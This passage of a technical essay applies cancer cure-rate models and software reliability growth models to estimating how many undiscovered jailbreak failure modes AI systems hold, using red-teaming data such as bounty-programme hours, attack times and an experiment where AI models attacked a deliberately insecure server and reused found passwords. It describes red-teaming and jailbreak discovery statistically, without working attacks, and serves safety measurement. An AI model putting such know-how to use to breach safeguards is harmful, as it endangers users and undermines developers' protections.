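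Putter and Andersen admit that their wave looks contrived, but note that some real trials produce a similar pattern because doctors check for progression only at scheduled visits. Red-teaming also has lulls. A team may run out of ideas in the first 50 hours and find nothing for the next 200, until someone publishes a new technique and discoveries resume. That plateau would reflect the techniques available at the time and would be little guide to the number of failure modes.

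They also object more broadly to cure models in medicine, because patients may die of something else before they can relapse. In data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated those deaths as ordinary censoring predicted relapse rates of 13% and 16% in two age groups, but the actual rates were 11% and 14%. The predictions were too high because the model estimated how many patients would relapse if nobody died of other causes.

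This objection is weaker for AI systems. A developer may withdraw or replace a model before testers break it, but it still makes sense to ask what the testers would have found with more time, and that is often what the developer wants to know. The exception is when a developer withdraws a model because it seemed weak. Censoring would then remove the systems most likely to fail and make the rest look too robust.

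Mudunkotuwa and colleagues view cure models more favourably, provided that follow-up is demonstrably long. They also allow "cured" to mean that the hazard becomes negligible without reaching zero. For red-teaming, N would then be the number of failure modes that testers of a given kind can find with reasonable effort. This number is easier to defend than a count of all existing failure modes, but it leaves out failures that a more skilled attacker might find next year.

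The choice between these positions depends on whether there is a reason, apart from the data, to expect discoveries to stop. In the leukaemia trial, the reason is that doctors usually consider patients cured if they survive for five years. No comparable evidence exists for jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested for them, so under the guidance, expert judgement would probably rule out a cure model before anyone ran a test.

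Even a sound study's results can depend on how people look for events. In a transplant study with 48 patients, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found that the data supported a cure model when they cut the follow-up at one year, when active monitoring ended, but not over the full 1.6 years. AI testing has a similar break at release, when members of the public, who may not report what they find, take over from paid testers, so joining the two periods into one survival curve would be risky.

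### First-discovery times for AI systems

The best-known attack times are the AI Security Institute's 10 minutes and over 7 hours for models released six months apart. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and the details support this description. The expert found and applied an already public vulnerability on the earlier model, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak on the later one. The 10 minutes therefore cover only finding and using someone else's discovery, which took an unknown amount of effort.

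The times also vary widely among models of the same period. Davies mentions about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and about 5 hours for another's. A single θ for "advanced AI systems" would average over very different levels of investment in safeguards, so a serious analysis would need covariates and even more systems.

Developers' own programmes involve many more hours but very few events. In its first bounty programme, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody managed this. The demonstration in February 2025 used eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It did not change the classifiers during the demonstration, so the pool of failure modes stayed fixed.

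Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* covers a later version of the defence. Testers made 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The table also includes the Claude Fable 5 bounty programme mentioned earlier, using the hours SecurityWeek reported.

| Programme | Participants | Hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, bounty | 183 | over 3,000 | 0 |
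| Classifier demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 | 1 |
| Next-generation classifiers | not given | over 1,700 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5, bounty | not given | over 1,000 | 0 |

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also said that outside groups, including the US government and the AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers can't use such a total in a survival analysis without a breakdown by model and tester.

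Adding up the hours of hundreds of people relies on a strong assumption. Participants in the demonstration averaged about 11 hours each. If k is 1, 339 people working separately for 11 hours are equivalent to one person working for 3,700. If k is 2 (a rising hazard), the group's total hazard over those hours is 339 times smaller than the single tester's, and if k is 0.5 (a falling hazard), it is about 18 times larger. The published totals are not enough to tell which value of k is closest to the truth.

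*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the later defence, compares systems partly by their "minimum vulnerability discovery time". The promotion time model uses this quantity, and developers can evidently record it. Publishing it for every system, along with the hours of each tester who found nothing, would be more informative than publishing total hours and would take little extra work.

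### What a fit could return

An analyst could treat the four programmes in the table as four systems of one type, set k to 1, and place the demonstration's universal jailbreak at 3,000 hours. (If the work went at an even pace, it came between 2,600 and 3,700 hours.) A model with θ = 1 and λ = 10,000 hours then fits the data about as well as one with θ = 100 and λ = 870,000 hours, under which the data are only 1.2 times as probable. For a system still unbroken at 3,000 hours, the expected number of hidden failure modes is 0.7 under the first model and nearly 100 under the second.

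The same data do give a usable estimate of the ratio θ/λ, about one universal jailbreak per 8,700 hours of testing. An analyst can use this rate without knowing how many failure modes exist. With data from more systems, they could compare it between developers or between kinds of safety training. They could also use it to make a modest forecast, such as a chance of about 94% that 500 hours of similar testing would find no universal jailbreak in a similar new release.

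FAR.AI's leaderboard has a better design because it ran the same attacks on all four models. The attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in either would cost more than $14,000. This gives two events and two censored observations, with a long plateau in the survival curve at 50%. Taken at face value, that plateau implies θ = 0.7.

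But FAR.AI also reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models. Many of these may exploit the same few failure modes, since an automated toolkit produced them by recombining a set of building blocks. Even so, under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.7, fewer than one system in a thousand would have more than four failure modes. More likely, the two pairs of models have very different values of θ, λ or both, and the plateau reflects this difference.

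When testers break every system, first-discovery times can rule out a small θ. If 30 comparable systems all broke, an analyst could be 95% confident that the zero-failure probability was below 9.5%, so θ was above 2.3. With 10 systems, the lower bound on θ would be 1.3. There is no upper bound, because as θ and λ increase together the model approaches an ordinary Weibull distribution with no plateau, which may fit just as well.

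A study that could estimate θ would need fewer hours than the bounty totals suggest. If θ is 3 and λ is 100 hours, testing 30 systems for up to 400 hours each, and stopping each test at the first discovery, would take about 1,800 hours because most systems would break early. The 3,700 hours that participants spent on one demonstration would have covered about 60 systems. It would be harder to find 30 systems with independent failure modes and testers whose skill stays constant. Even with these, about one such study in five would give no upper limit on θ because every system would break within 400 hours. Recording later discoveries in each system would provide more information about λ, but the promotion time model uses only the first.

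## How does it compare with software reliability growth models?

Software engineers have used later discoveries, as well as the first, since the early 1970s. With a software reliability growth model, they fit a curve to the times at which testers found faults in one program, then extend it to estimate how many faults remain. A fault is a defect in the code and corresponds to a failure mode in an AI system. One of the most popular growth models makes exactly the same assumptions as the promotion time model with exponential discovery times. It differs only in using every discovery from one system instead of the first discovery from each of many.

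### From the first discovery to the whole sequence

Start from the promotion time assumptions and cut the testing period into intervals. Each failure mode falls into a given interval with a probability equal to the rise in F over that interval. If someone sorts a Poisson number of objects independently into boxes, the counts in the boxes are also Poisson, and they are independent of one another. The number of failure modes found by time t is therefore Poisson with mean

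m(t) = θF(t)

and the number found in one interval says nothing about the number in the next. Statisticians call such a sequence a non-homogeneous Poisson process, and m(t) is its mean function. With θ = 3, λ = 100 hours and k = 1, testers find 1.18 failure modes on average in the first 50 hours and 0.72 in the next 50, which leaves 1.10 for later.

The probability that a Poisson process has produced no events by time t is exp(−m(t)), where m(t) is the expected number of events by then. Here m(t) = θF(t), so this probability is exp(−θF(t)), the survival function of the promotion time model, and the model's hazard θf(t) is the rate of the process. Counts in non-overlapping intervals are independent, which explains the earlier result that, when θ and F are known, a discovery doesn't change the expected number of failure modes still undiscovered.

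Goel and Okumoto proposed the exponential version for software in 1979, fourteen years before the earliest form of the cancer model:

m(t) = θ(1 − exp(−bt))

Here b is the discovery rate of each fault, or 1/λ. Huang, Lyu and Kuo (2003), in *A Unified Scheme of Some Nonhomogenous Poisson Process Models for Software Reliability*, list this model among about ten of the same type. The list also includes Goel's own generalisation of it, m(t) = θ(1 − exp(−bt^c)), which he introduced for programs whose failure rate rises slightly before it falls. This is the Weibull version, with c as the shape k and b equal to 1/λ^k.

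The equivalence means the two approaches share a limitation. If testing stops at time T, either kind of data provides information about the curve θF(t) only up to T, but θ is the height at which the curve eventually levels off.

### Ten discoveries in 100 hours

Suppose a team tests one AI system for 100 hours and finds ten failure modes, at 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, 28, 38, 52, 70 and 95 hours. If an analyst kept only the first discovery, the promotion time estimate would be θ = 1/F(2), which is 24 if λ is 46 hours and 500 if λ is 1,000 hours. The analyst couldn't tell from that one discovery which λ is right.

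The full list contains more information because the discoveries slow down. Five came in the first 20 hours and five in the next 80. The likelihood, which measures how probable the data are for given values of the parameters, is

L = θⁿ × f(t₁) f(t₂) … f(tₙ) × exp(−θF(T))

The last factor accounts for all the time in which the team found nothing. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives n/θ − F(T) = 0, so the estimate is

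θ̂ = n/F(T)

The estimated total is the number found divided by the fraction that testers should have found by now. If that fraction is 50%, the estimate is twice the number found.

For exponential times, the best value of b satisfies

1/b = (average discovery time) + T/(exp(bT) − 1)

The average of the ten times is 33.3 hours, which gives b = 0.0215 per hour, or a λ of about 46 hours. F(T) at hour 100 is then 0.884, and θ̂ is 10/0.884, or 11.3. On this estimate, 1.3 failure modes remain on average, and the chance that none remains is 27%.

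The equation for b has a solution only if the average discovery time is less than T/2. Ten discoveries spread evenly over 100 hours would give an infinite estimate of θ, because a steady discovery rate gives no evidence that the failures are running out. *Large Sample Theory for Statistical Inference in Several Software Reliability Models* (Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen, 1988) states more generally that the estimates do not exist if the discovery rate does not decline. When testing is short compared with λ, nearly half of all campaigns give no finite estimate.

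The estimate of 11.3 is also very imprecise. With λ fixed at 1,000 hours, θ̂ rises to 105, yet the ten discovery times are still about one-fifth as probable as under the best fit. As θ grows without limit, the Goel–Okumoto model becomes a constant rate of discovery, and even this falls within the usual 95% limits for these data. Because of the same trade-off between θ and λ, even an analyst who was certain that the model was correct could not set an upper limit on θ.

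### A fixed number of faults

Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model treats the number of faults as a fixed but unknown N. Each remaining fault contributes the same amount φ to the discovery rate, so the rate starts at φN and drops by φ with every find. If N is 20 and φ is 0.01 per hour, testers start with one find every 5 hours on average and slow to one every 10 hours once they have removed ten faults. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the rate declines smoothly with time, regardless of what the testers have found. Geurts and colleagues consider Jelinski–Moranda much more realistic and suggest treating Goel–Okumoto as an approximation that is easier to analyse.

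Langberg and Singpurwalla showed that the Jelinski–Moranda model becomes the Goel–Okumoto model if N has a Poisson distribution with mean θ. They also derived several other growth models by giving the unknown quantities different prior distributions. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, credits them with the general principle that any Poisson process with a finite expected total arises from a Poisson number of independent discovery times.

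Miller then shows that a single testing campaign can't reveal which of the two models is right. Given that the team made ten finds in 100 hours, both models imply that the ten times are independent draws from the same distribution, F(t)/F(100). The only other data is the count, and a single count of ten can't show whether the total number of faults is fixed or Poisson-distributed.

The choice of model still affects the estimate. For the ten discoveries, the most likely N under Jelinski–Moranda is 10, which leaves no failure modes undiscovered, whereas the estimate under Goel–Okumoto is that 1.3 remain. The zero is weak evidence that none remain, since every N up to 22 falls within the usual 95% limits. Miller warns that two models may fit the data equally well and still give different predictions.

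### The total comes from the assumed curve

The likelihood can also be written as a product of two parts:

[θF(T)]ⁿ exp(−θF(T)) × [f(t₁)/F(T)] [f(t₂)/F(T)] … [f(tₙ)/F(T)]

The number of finds determines θF(T), and their spacing determines the shape of F before T, but the data don't determine F(T) itself, the fraction found so far. An analyst could choose a different F that has the same shape up to hour 100 but reaches only 0.10 by then instead of 0.884, with most failure modes taking far longer to find. The likelihood would be identical, and θ̂ would be 100. Goel–Okumoto gives 11.3 because it assumes an exponential curve, whose shape before hour 100 fixes the height at which it later levels off.

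Some respectable growth models never level off. In Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, from 1984, each discovery reduces the discovery rate by the same percentage, and the mean function is

m(t) = γ log(1 + t/β)

The best fit to the ten discoveries has γ = 4.6 and β = 12.8 hours, so each discovery lowers the discovery rate by about 20%. The expected number of discoveries keeps growing as long as testing continues, but more and more slowly. Another model of this kind is the power law, in which m(t) is proportional to t^k. Duane used it for equipment in the 1960s. The best fit to these data has k = 0.62.

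Huang and colleagues also list a model by Yamada and Osaki with two types of fault, one easy to find and one hard. One version that fits the ten discoveries has an average of 8.4 easy failure modes with a λ of 33 hours, and 200 hard ones with a λ of 10,000 hours. The next table compares the fits. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of L, so higher is better, and a difference of 1 means the data are 2.7 times as probable under the model with the higher value.

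| Model | Log-likelihood | Expected finds in the next 20 hours | Expected finds from hour 100 to hour 1,000 | Expected finds if testing never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | −31.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | −31.4 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Musa–Okumoto | −31.1 | 0.7 | 10 | no limit |
| Easy and hard types | −31.2 | 0.6 | 17 | 198 |
| Power law | −31.7 | 1.2 | 31 | no limit |

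All five models fit about equally well. The data are less than twice as probable under the best-fitting model as under the worst, and no reasonable test could reject any of the five. Their forecasts for the next 20 hours are within a factor of about 2.6 of each other, but their forecasts to hour 1,000 differ by a factor of more than 20, and their estimates of the total number of failure modes range from about 11 to infinity.

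Even with dozens of discoveries, models that fit the data about equally well can make very different predictions. In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, Miller (1988) generated around 50 failures over 100 units of time from a process with a constant rate. A straight line and a Musa–Okumoto curve both fit the failures closely, and they differ by no more than the noise in the data. Over the next 100 units, however, the straight line predicts 50 more failures and the curve about 27.

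### When some failures are much harder to find

Goel–Okumoto and Jelinski–Moranda both assume that all faults are equally easy to find. Miller's 1985 report removes this assumption. In his exponential order statistic models, each fault i has a constant discovery rate rᵢ, and the expected number found by time t is the sum of 1 − exp(−rᵢt) over all faults. The models are called this because the observed times are exponential times put in order. The report derives the main growth models as special cases, each with a different pattern of rates.

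A constant rate for each fault is a good approximation when a program receives random, independent inputs and each fault affects a small proportion of them. Miller acknowledges that the approximation can fail if inputs change systematically over time, as they do when red-teamers choose their next attack deliberately. Faults may not be independent either. In experiments at a NASA laboratory, a program with two faults sometimes failed more often than the faults' separate failure rates would imply. Jailbreaks that combine several weak techniques could have a similar effect.

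When rates are unequal, testers tend to find the easy faults first. The overall rate of discovery then falls quickly at the start and more slowly later, even if no individual fault has changed. Miller shows that the discovery rate must always fall, the fall must always become gentler, and the higher derivatives must continue to alternate in sign. A Weibull density meets these conditions if and only if k is 1 or less.

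A Weibull distribution with k below 1 is therefore mathematically the same as a mixture of exponential distributions with different rates. Miller works out the mixture for k = 0.5. If λ is 100 hours, the easiest tenth of failure modes each take less than about 3 hours to find on average, and the hardest tenth take more than 540 hours. A fitted k of 0.5 may mean that testers used up their best ideas early, or that every failure mode has a constant rate and some are much harder to find. We can't tell which explanation is right from the discovery times alone. If k is above 1, unequal difficulty can't be the whole explanation, and something else, such as testers' growing skill, must have raised the rate.

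Miller also places the finite and infinite models on a single scale by letting the faults' rates follow a gamma pattern with shape parameter α. When α is very large, the rates are nearly equal and the model approaches Goel–Okumoto or Jelinski–Moranda. As α falls, the rates spread out and a larger share of the faults are very hard to find. At α = 0 the model becomes Musa–Okumoto, and negative values lead towards the power law. The expected number of faults is finite when α is above zero and infinite otherwise, but models with α slightly above and slightly below zero produce almost the same data over any limited period. Miller concludes that no sharp boundary separates finite from infinite models in practice.

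Miller treats an infinite number of faults as a possible approximation to a large finite number. Two patterns observed in real software also point towards the infinite models. In experiments by Nagel, researchers debugged the same program up to 50 times, starting from its original state each time, to estimate the rate of each fault separately. The rates formed a roughly geometric series, in which each fault was rarer than the one before by a constant factor. This leads approximately to the Musa–Okumoto model. Phillips, at IBM, found that the number of faults with a given rate followed an inverse power of the rate, which leads to the power-law model.

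Adams reported Phillips's pattern in a study of IBM software that also gave evidence about rare faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A tester with 100 hours would have roughly a 1 in 440,000 chance of finding any given one of these faults.

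Whether such faults matter depends on how much people use the software. A thousand of them would together cause about one error every five years on a single machine, so its owner might never notice them. But an AI service that a million people each use for an hour a day accumulates 5,000 years of use in about six weeks. If its failure modes were anything like IBM's faults, users would keep finding new ones long after a red team had almost stopped finding any. A count of all the remaining failure modes would consist mostly of ones that no practical amount of testing would find.

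### How well growth models have predicted

Growth models have a mixed record. *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model* reports that predictions from Jelinski–Moranda are often grossly inaccurate. The paper's Bayesian version sometimes does better, but both versions tend to be too optimistic. The paper attributes this to an implausible assumption that they share, presumably that all faults are equally easy to find. Under that assumption, the slowdown after testers find the easy faults would look like a sign that few faults are left, making the predictions too optimistic.

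*Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council review of the field for US defence systems, concludes that software growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of a system still in development. Its main reason is that repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so reliability doesn't improve steadily. It adds that the same program has different reliability for different users, so a model based on time alone is hard to build. The report favours predictions based on measurements of the software itself, such as its complexity and how much of its code has changed recently. It is unclear what the equivalent measurements would be for a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from training and not from lines of code.

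The Goel-Okumoto model also has a mathematical problem. Jeske and Pham (2001), in *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model*, proved that the estimates of θ and b are not consistent as testing time grows, meaning that they do not settle on the true values. Developers might expect longer testing to improve the estimates without limit, since it is the natural way to improve a program before release.

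This is because a program with 11 faults can yield at most 11 discovery times, however long the testers continue. Once they have found all the faults, θ̂ equals the actual number of faults, which is a single draw from a Poisson distribution. If θ is 11.3, that draw typically differs from it by about 3. The estimate of b also uses only those 11 times. Nayak, Bose and Kundu (2008), in *On inconsistency of estimators of parameters of non-homogeneous Poisson process models*, extended the proof to every Poisson process model with a finite expected total, which includes the Weibull version.

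A developer concerned with one system needs to know the actual number of failure modes more than the mean of the distribution it came from, and under the model's assumptions very long testing would reveal that number. The inconsistency matters more to a developer who wants to apply θ̂ to the next release or who relies on the textbook formulas for margins of error. Geurts and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the testing time fixed and letting the number of faults grow. They expect their results to be useful when there are many faults and testers have found more than a small fraction of them but not nearly all, so ten discoveries are probably too few.

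Littlewood and Strigini are more favourable. They accept that no single growth model is reliable for every program and that nobody can tell in advance which will work. But an analyst can run several models on the same program, compare each one's past predictions with what happened, and gradually learn which to trust. They say this often produces accurate predictions, provided the testing resembles real use and the reliability target is modest.

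Failure data from a military-style command and control system also show why ambitious reliability targets are out of reach. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it was 1,054 units. Testing time had increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such diminishing returns to differences between faults, since those that remain are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

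With ten discoveries, a red team could hardly use their method of comparing past predictions, because the team would have only a handful to compare. It could still make short-term forecasts that don't depend on choosing one model. Miller and Ariela Sofer argue, in a paper included in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991), that nobody can justify a prediction based on a single family of curves. They assume only the conditions that unequal constant rates impose on the curve, and work out the highest and lowest paths the discovery rate could follow from its present level.

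A simple version needs only two of those conditions, that the rate never rises and that its decline never speeds up. In the ten-discovery example, the Goel–Okumoto fit puts the rate at hour 100 at 2.8 per 100 hours. The highest path these conditions allow from there keeps the rate at 2.8 indefinitely, while the lowest continues down in a straight line and reaches zero 46 hours later.

| Period after hour 100 | Lowest path | Highest path |
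|---|---|---|
| Next 20 hours | 0.4 finds | 0.6 finds |
| Next 900 hours | 0.7 finds | 25 finds |

The bounds are narrow enough to help with planning over the next 20 hours but nearly useless over the next 900. Even the 20-hour forecast is less certain than it looks, because it starts from a fitted rate. Under the Musa–Okumoto fit, the rate at hour 100 is 4.1 per 100 hours instead of 2.8, a larger difference than that between the two paths over 20 hours.

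Miller's 1988 report similarly concludes that growth models have worked at moderate levels of reliability, where testers see a fair number of failures and can test for much longer than the typical time between them. In that setting, a rough estimate can be valuable to a manager even if the model's assumptions are false. A red team could use such an estimate for questions such as whether another week is likely to produce a new failure mode, but not to support a claim that only one or two are left.

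### Do failures of language models follow a known curve?

If researchers knew from experience which curve AI failures follow, they could extend it with more confidence. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose one for language models. They consider a model used for a fixed purpose, such as reviewing contracts, with the same tools, kinds of user and standards of success throughout. Their postulate is that after M observed failures, the number of distinct recurring types is at most

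A + σ log M

up to a ceiling set by the application. The constants A and σ depend on the application. Apart from the ceiling, this has the same logarithmic shape as Musa–Okumoto, with the number of failures as the clock in place of hours. It concerns ordinary errors in tasks such as mathematics and coding, not jailbreaks.

The support comes from published catalogues of errors, which typically sort 10,000 to 300,000 failures into 8 to 20 categories. One catalogue covers 83 models and 35 datasets with only 17 categories. Arbuzov and colleagues infer values of σ between 0.87 and 1.85. If the true curve is close to their limit with σ at 1.85, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

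The number of categories depends partly on the people who define them. A researcher who wants a readable catalogue will probably stop at around 20 whether the dataset contains 10,000 failures or a million, and this alone would make the number of categories seem to grow slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish the named categories from the hidden failure modes they stand for, and say that nobody has measured how well the two correspond.

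The number of failure types might instead grow like the number of different words in ordinary text. Under Heaps' law, that number grows roughly as a power of the number of words read, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from 17 types, ten times as many failures would bring the total to about 21 under the logarithmic curve and about 54 under a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Software reliability modeling involves the same choice, between the logarithmic Musa–Okumoto model and the power-law model.

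Arbuzov and colleagues postulate logarithmic growth rather than fitting it to data. The existing catalogues give only one final count for each dataset, which is too little to determine the shape of the curve. The missing test, they say, is to draw random samples of increasing size from the failures of one fixed deployment and count the distinct types in each. A developer with a well-classified log could do this without any new testing. The result would show whether growth has been closer to a logarithm or a power law over the range observed, but the ceiling would remain unknown unless the curve had already begun to flatten towards it.

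## What happens when testers learn from earlier finds?

The promotion time model and the main growth models assume that finding one failure mode doesn't change how long it takes to find another. Red-teamers violate this assumption when they build on earlier finds, which is often the quickest way to find a new failure. A tester who gets one disguised request past a model's safeguards will try similar disguises next, so a single idea may lead to several discoveries in quick succession.

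Techniques also spread between teams. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's comparison of four models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took most of the building blocks for their attacks from papers, code repositories, forums and social media. They rarely copied a prompt exactly, since developers block prompts that circulate widely, but the idea behind a prompt can still work in a new form. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked even unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

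Techniques spread unevenly among testers. Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that looking for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, so researchers may not feel safe reporting what they find. One team could therefore keep a technique to itself for months before everyone else learns it at once.

Automated testing can also reuse earlier successes. The security company Gray Swan takes attacks for its own tests from the public red-teaming competitions it runs, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, looked for this kind of reuse within single runs. Four older AI models each attacked the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. One model, which kept its whole conversation history, tried passwords it had found in one service on another in 57% of runs.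 Two models that kept only about the last five exchanges never did. Memory may not fully explain the difference, because the models also differed in other ways, including how many steps they took.

The same experiment shows that testers don't search at random. GPT-4o-mini started with the file server in 82% of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with the web services. A failure mode in a neglected part of a system could stay hidden for a long time even if it would be easy to find once someone looked there.

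### Failures that come in families

The promotion time model is partly protected from the effects of learning because it uses only the first discovery in each system. Before then, a team can learn from its failed attempts but has no earlier find to build on. The difficulty is interpreting that first discovery.

Suppose that failure modes come in families, and that finding any member quickly leads testers to the rest. The number of families is Poisson with mean μ, and each family has m members. Let G(t) be the probability that testers have entered a given family by effort time t. The earlier derivation then applies with families in place of failure modes:

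S(t) = exp(−μG(t))

The family size m does not appear, except through its effect on G. If the members have independent discovery times with distribution F until someone finds the first, then testers enter the family at the earliest of m times, and

G(t) = 1 − (1 − F(t))^m

Suppose μ = 3, m = 5, and the discovery time for each failure mode is exponential with a mean of 100 hours. The average system then has 15 failure modes, and testers enter a given family after 20 hours on average. With enough data, a promotion time fit would return θ = 3 and λ = 20 hours, so it would miss four-fifths of the failure modes.

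| Effort time | No discovery, 3 families of 5 on average | No discovery, 15 unrelated failure modes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 20 hours | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 100 hours | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The fit still gives the correct zero-failure probability, since a system with no families has no failure modes. It may also give the number a developer needs, if one repair fixes a whole family. But it can't predict how many working jailbreaks attackers will have once they find the first one.

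Families also change what a discovery implies about the number of failure modes still hidden. At hour 20, an average of 1.1 families, or 5.5 failure modes, are still hidden. If the team makes its first discovery in that hour, the other four members of the same family are still hidden too, so the expected number still hidden is 9.5. Under the original assumptions, the discovery would not have changed the expected number.

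The total number of failure modes is overdispersed, which means it varies more than a Poisson count with the same mean. It equals m times a Poisson number, so its mean is mμ and its variance is m²μ. In the example, the mean is 15 and the variance is 75, while a Poisson count with that mean would have a variance of 15. A developer with full counts from many comparable systems could check for this. If the variance is about five times the mean, the failures probably arrive in groups, or the systems differ a great deal.

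Real families would have different sizes. Borges, Rodrigues and Balakrishnan, in *Correlated destructive generalized power series cure rate models and associated inference*, built a cancer model for cells that influence one another. In its Poisson version, a parameter ρ between 0 and 1 measures the association, and the number of cells has mean η/(1 − ρ) and variance η(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)². This is the same as a Poisson number of clusters with mean η, whose sizes follow a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − ρ). With η = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the mean is again 15, but the variance rises to 135. If treatment removes none of the cells, the survival function is

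S(t) = exp(−ηF(t) / (1 − ρ(1 − F(t))))

The curve still levels off at exp(−3), or 5%. The plateau depends only on the number of families, so it is the same whether every family has five members or a few have twenty.

### A burst of finds followed by quiet

A growth model uses every discovery, so its estimate should be higher than three failure modes. But under the model, the slowdown after a burst of discoveries implies that few failure modes remain to be found.

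Suppose a team finds five failure modes at hours 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, then nothing more before testing stops at hour 100. The average discovery time is 12 hours. The Goel–Okumoto model gives an estimated total of 5.001, which leaves 0.001 undiscovered on average. The upper end of the usual 95% range for the number remaining is only about 0.4.

Now suppose the five finds were one family, systems of this type have three families on average, and testers need 100 hours on average to enter each one. After 100 hours, 1.1 families remain on average, or 5.5 failure modes at five per family. Testers would enter exactly one family in the first 100 hours in 28% of such systems, so this case is not rare.

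The growth model's estimate is also far too precise, because the model counts one lucky discovery as five independent ones. Counted separately, the five finds rule out a constant discovery rate at the usual 95% level. If the analyst instead groups them as one find at hour 10, a constant rate is well within the limits, so the data put no upper limit on how many failure modes remain undiscovered. Grouping related finds before fitting the model therefore shows that these data can't support a good estimate.

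### When learning makes the estimate too high

Learning can also push the error in the opposite direction. Suppose a system has exactly five failure modes, and what the team learns from each find makes the others easier to find. The team finds them at hours 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90. None remain at hour 100, but Goel–Okumoto gives an infinite estimate because the average discovery time is more than 50 hours, half the testing time. The pace stayed steady because the rate of finding each remaining failure mode rose fivefold as the number remaining fell from five to one.

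If testers make a burst of discoveries early in the campaign, the model underestimates how many failure modes remain, because discoveries then appear to run out. A late burst leads it to overestimate, since discoveries appear to keep coming. The model will also usually overestimate if testers gradually get better throughout the campaign.

The promotion time model can overestimate θ in the same way when testers carry knowledge from one system to the next. Suppose that θ is 3 and that λ was 100 hours in earlier studies, but experience has since cut it to 50. After 20 hours of testing, 37% of systems are still unbroken. An analyst who kept the old λ would estimate θ at 5.5, almost twice its true value.

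In the more extreme DeepSeek case, the measured time to break the new model could be a few minutes because someone had already worked out how to break its predecessor. When one published technique breaks several systems, those breaks also provide less evidence than the same number found independently.

### Testers of different skill

Even without learning, skill varies between teams. Suppose each system goes to a different team, and let Z be a multiplier for that team's rate of first discovery, with an average of 1 across teams. For a known Z, the survival function is exp(−ZθF(t)).

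Let Z have a gamma distribution, as θ did earlier, with mean 1 and variance v. For any positive s, the average of exp(−sZ) is then (1 + vs)^(−1/v). Putting s = θF(t) gives the survival function across all teams:

S(t) = (1 + vθF(t))^(−1/v)

As v approaches zero, this reduces to exp(−θF(t)). When θ is 3, the plateau is 5% if all teams are equally skilled, 16% if v is 0.5 and 25% if v is 1. An analyst who fitted the ordinary promotion time model to a 25% plateau would estimate θ as 1.4 instead of 3.

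Z is best understood as how many of the failure modes a team can find at all. If skill changed only speed, every team would eventually find everything and the plateau would stay at 5%. Early in testing, when F is small, a difference in how fast teams find failure modes has nearly the same effect on the curve as a difference in how many they can find.

The same formula applies if the teams are identical and the systems differ. *Destructive cure models with proportional hazards lifetimes and associated likelihood inference* (Balakrishnan and Barui, 2021) derives it as a special case, in which the number of hidden causes is negative binomial. This distribution has mean θ and variance θ + vθ², so with θ = 3 and v = 1 the variance is 12, four times that of a Poisson count with the same mean.

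First-discovery data can't distinguish the two explanations, because their survival functions are equal at every t. Any set of discovery times and censored observations therefore has the same likelihood under both, however many systems are tested. If the systems differ, the 25% that no team broke have no failure modes, but if the teams differ, many of that 25% survived because they happened to be tested by a weak team.

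A developer could find out whether the variation is between systems or between teams by giving the unbroken systems to a second, randomly chosen team. With θ = 3, v = 1 and unlimited testing, the second team would break none of them if the variation is between systems. It would break 60% if the variation is between teams and a stronger team can find everything a weaker one can. This test requires a second observation on the same system, which ordinary first-discovery data don't include.

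Erdem's experiment suggests that the time to first discovery is not enough to measure a tester's skill. The four models that broke in typically had their first success at about step 4 to 6, but the share of runs that exploited all three services ranged from 25% for qwen2.5-coder to 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 61%, although an outage cut short 39 of its runs. The server was deliberately easy to attack and the instructions listed the stages to work through, so first times would probably differ more on real systems.

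### What richer cure models repair

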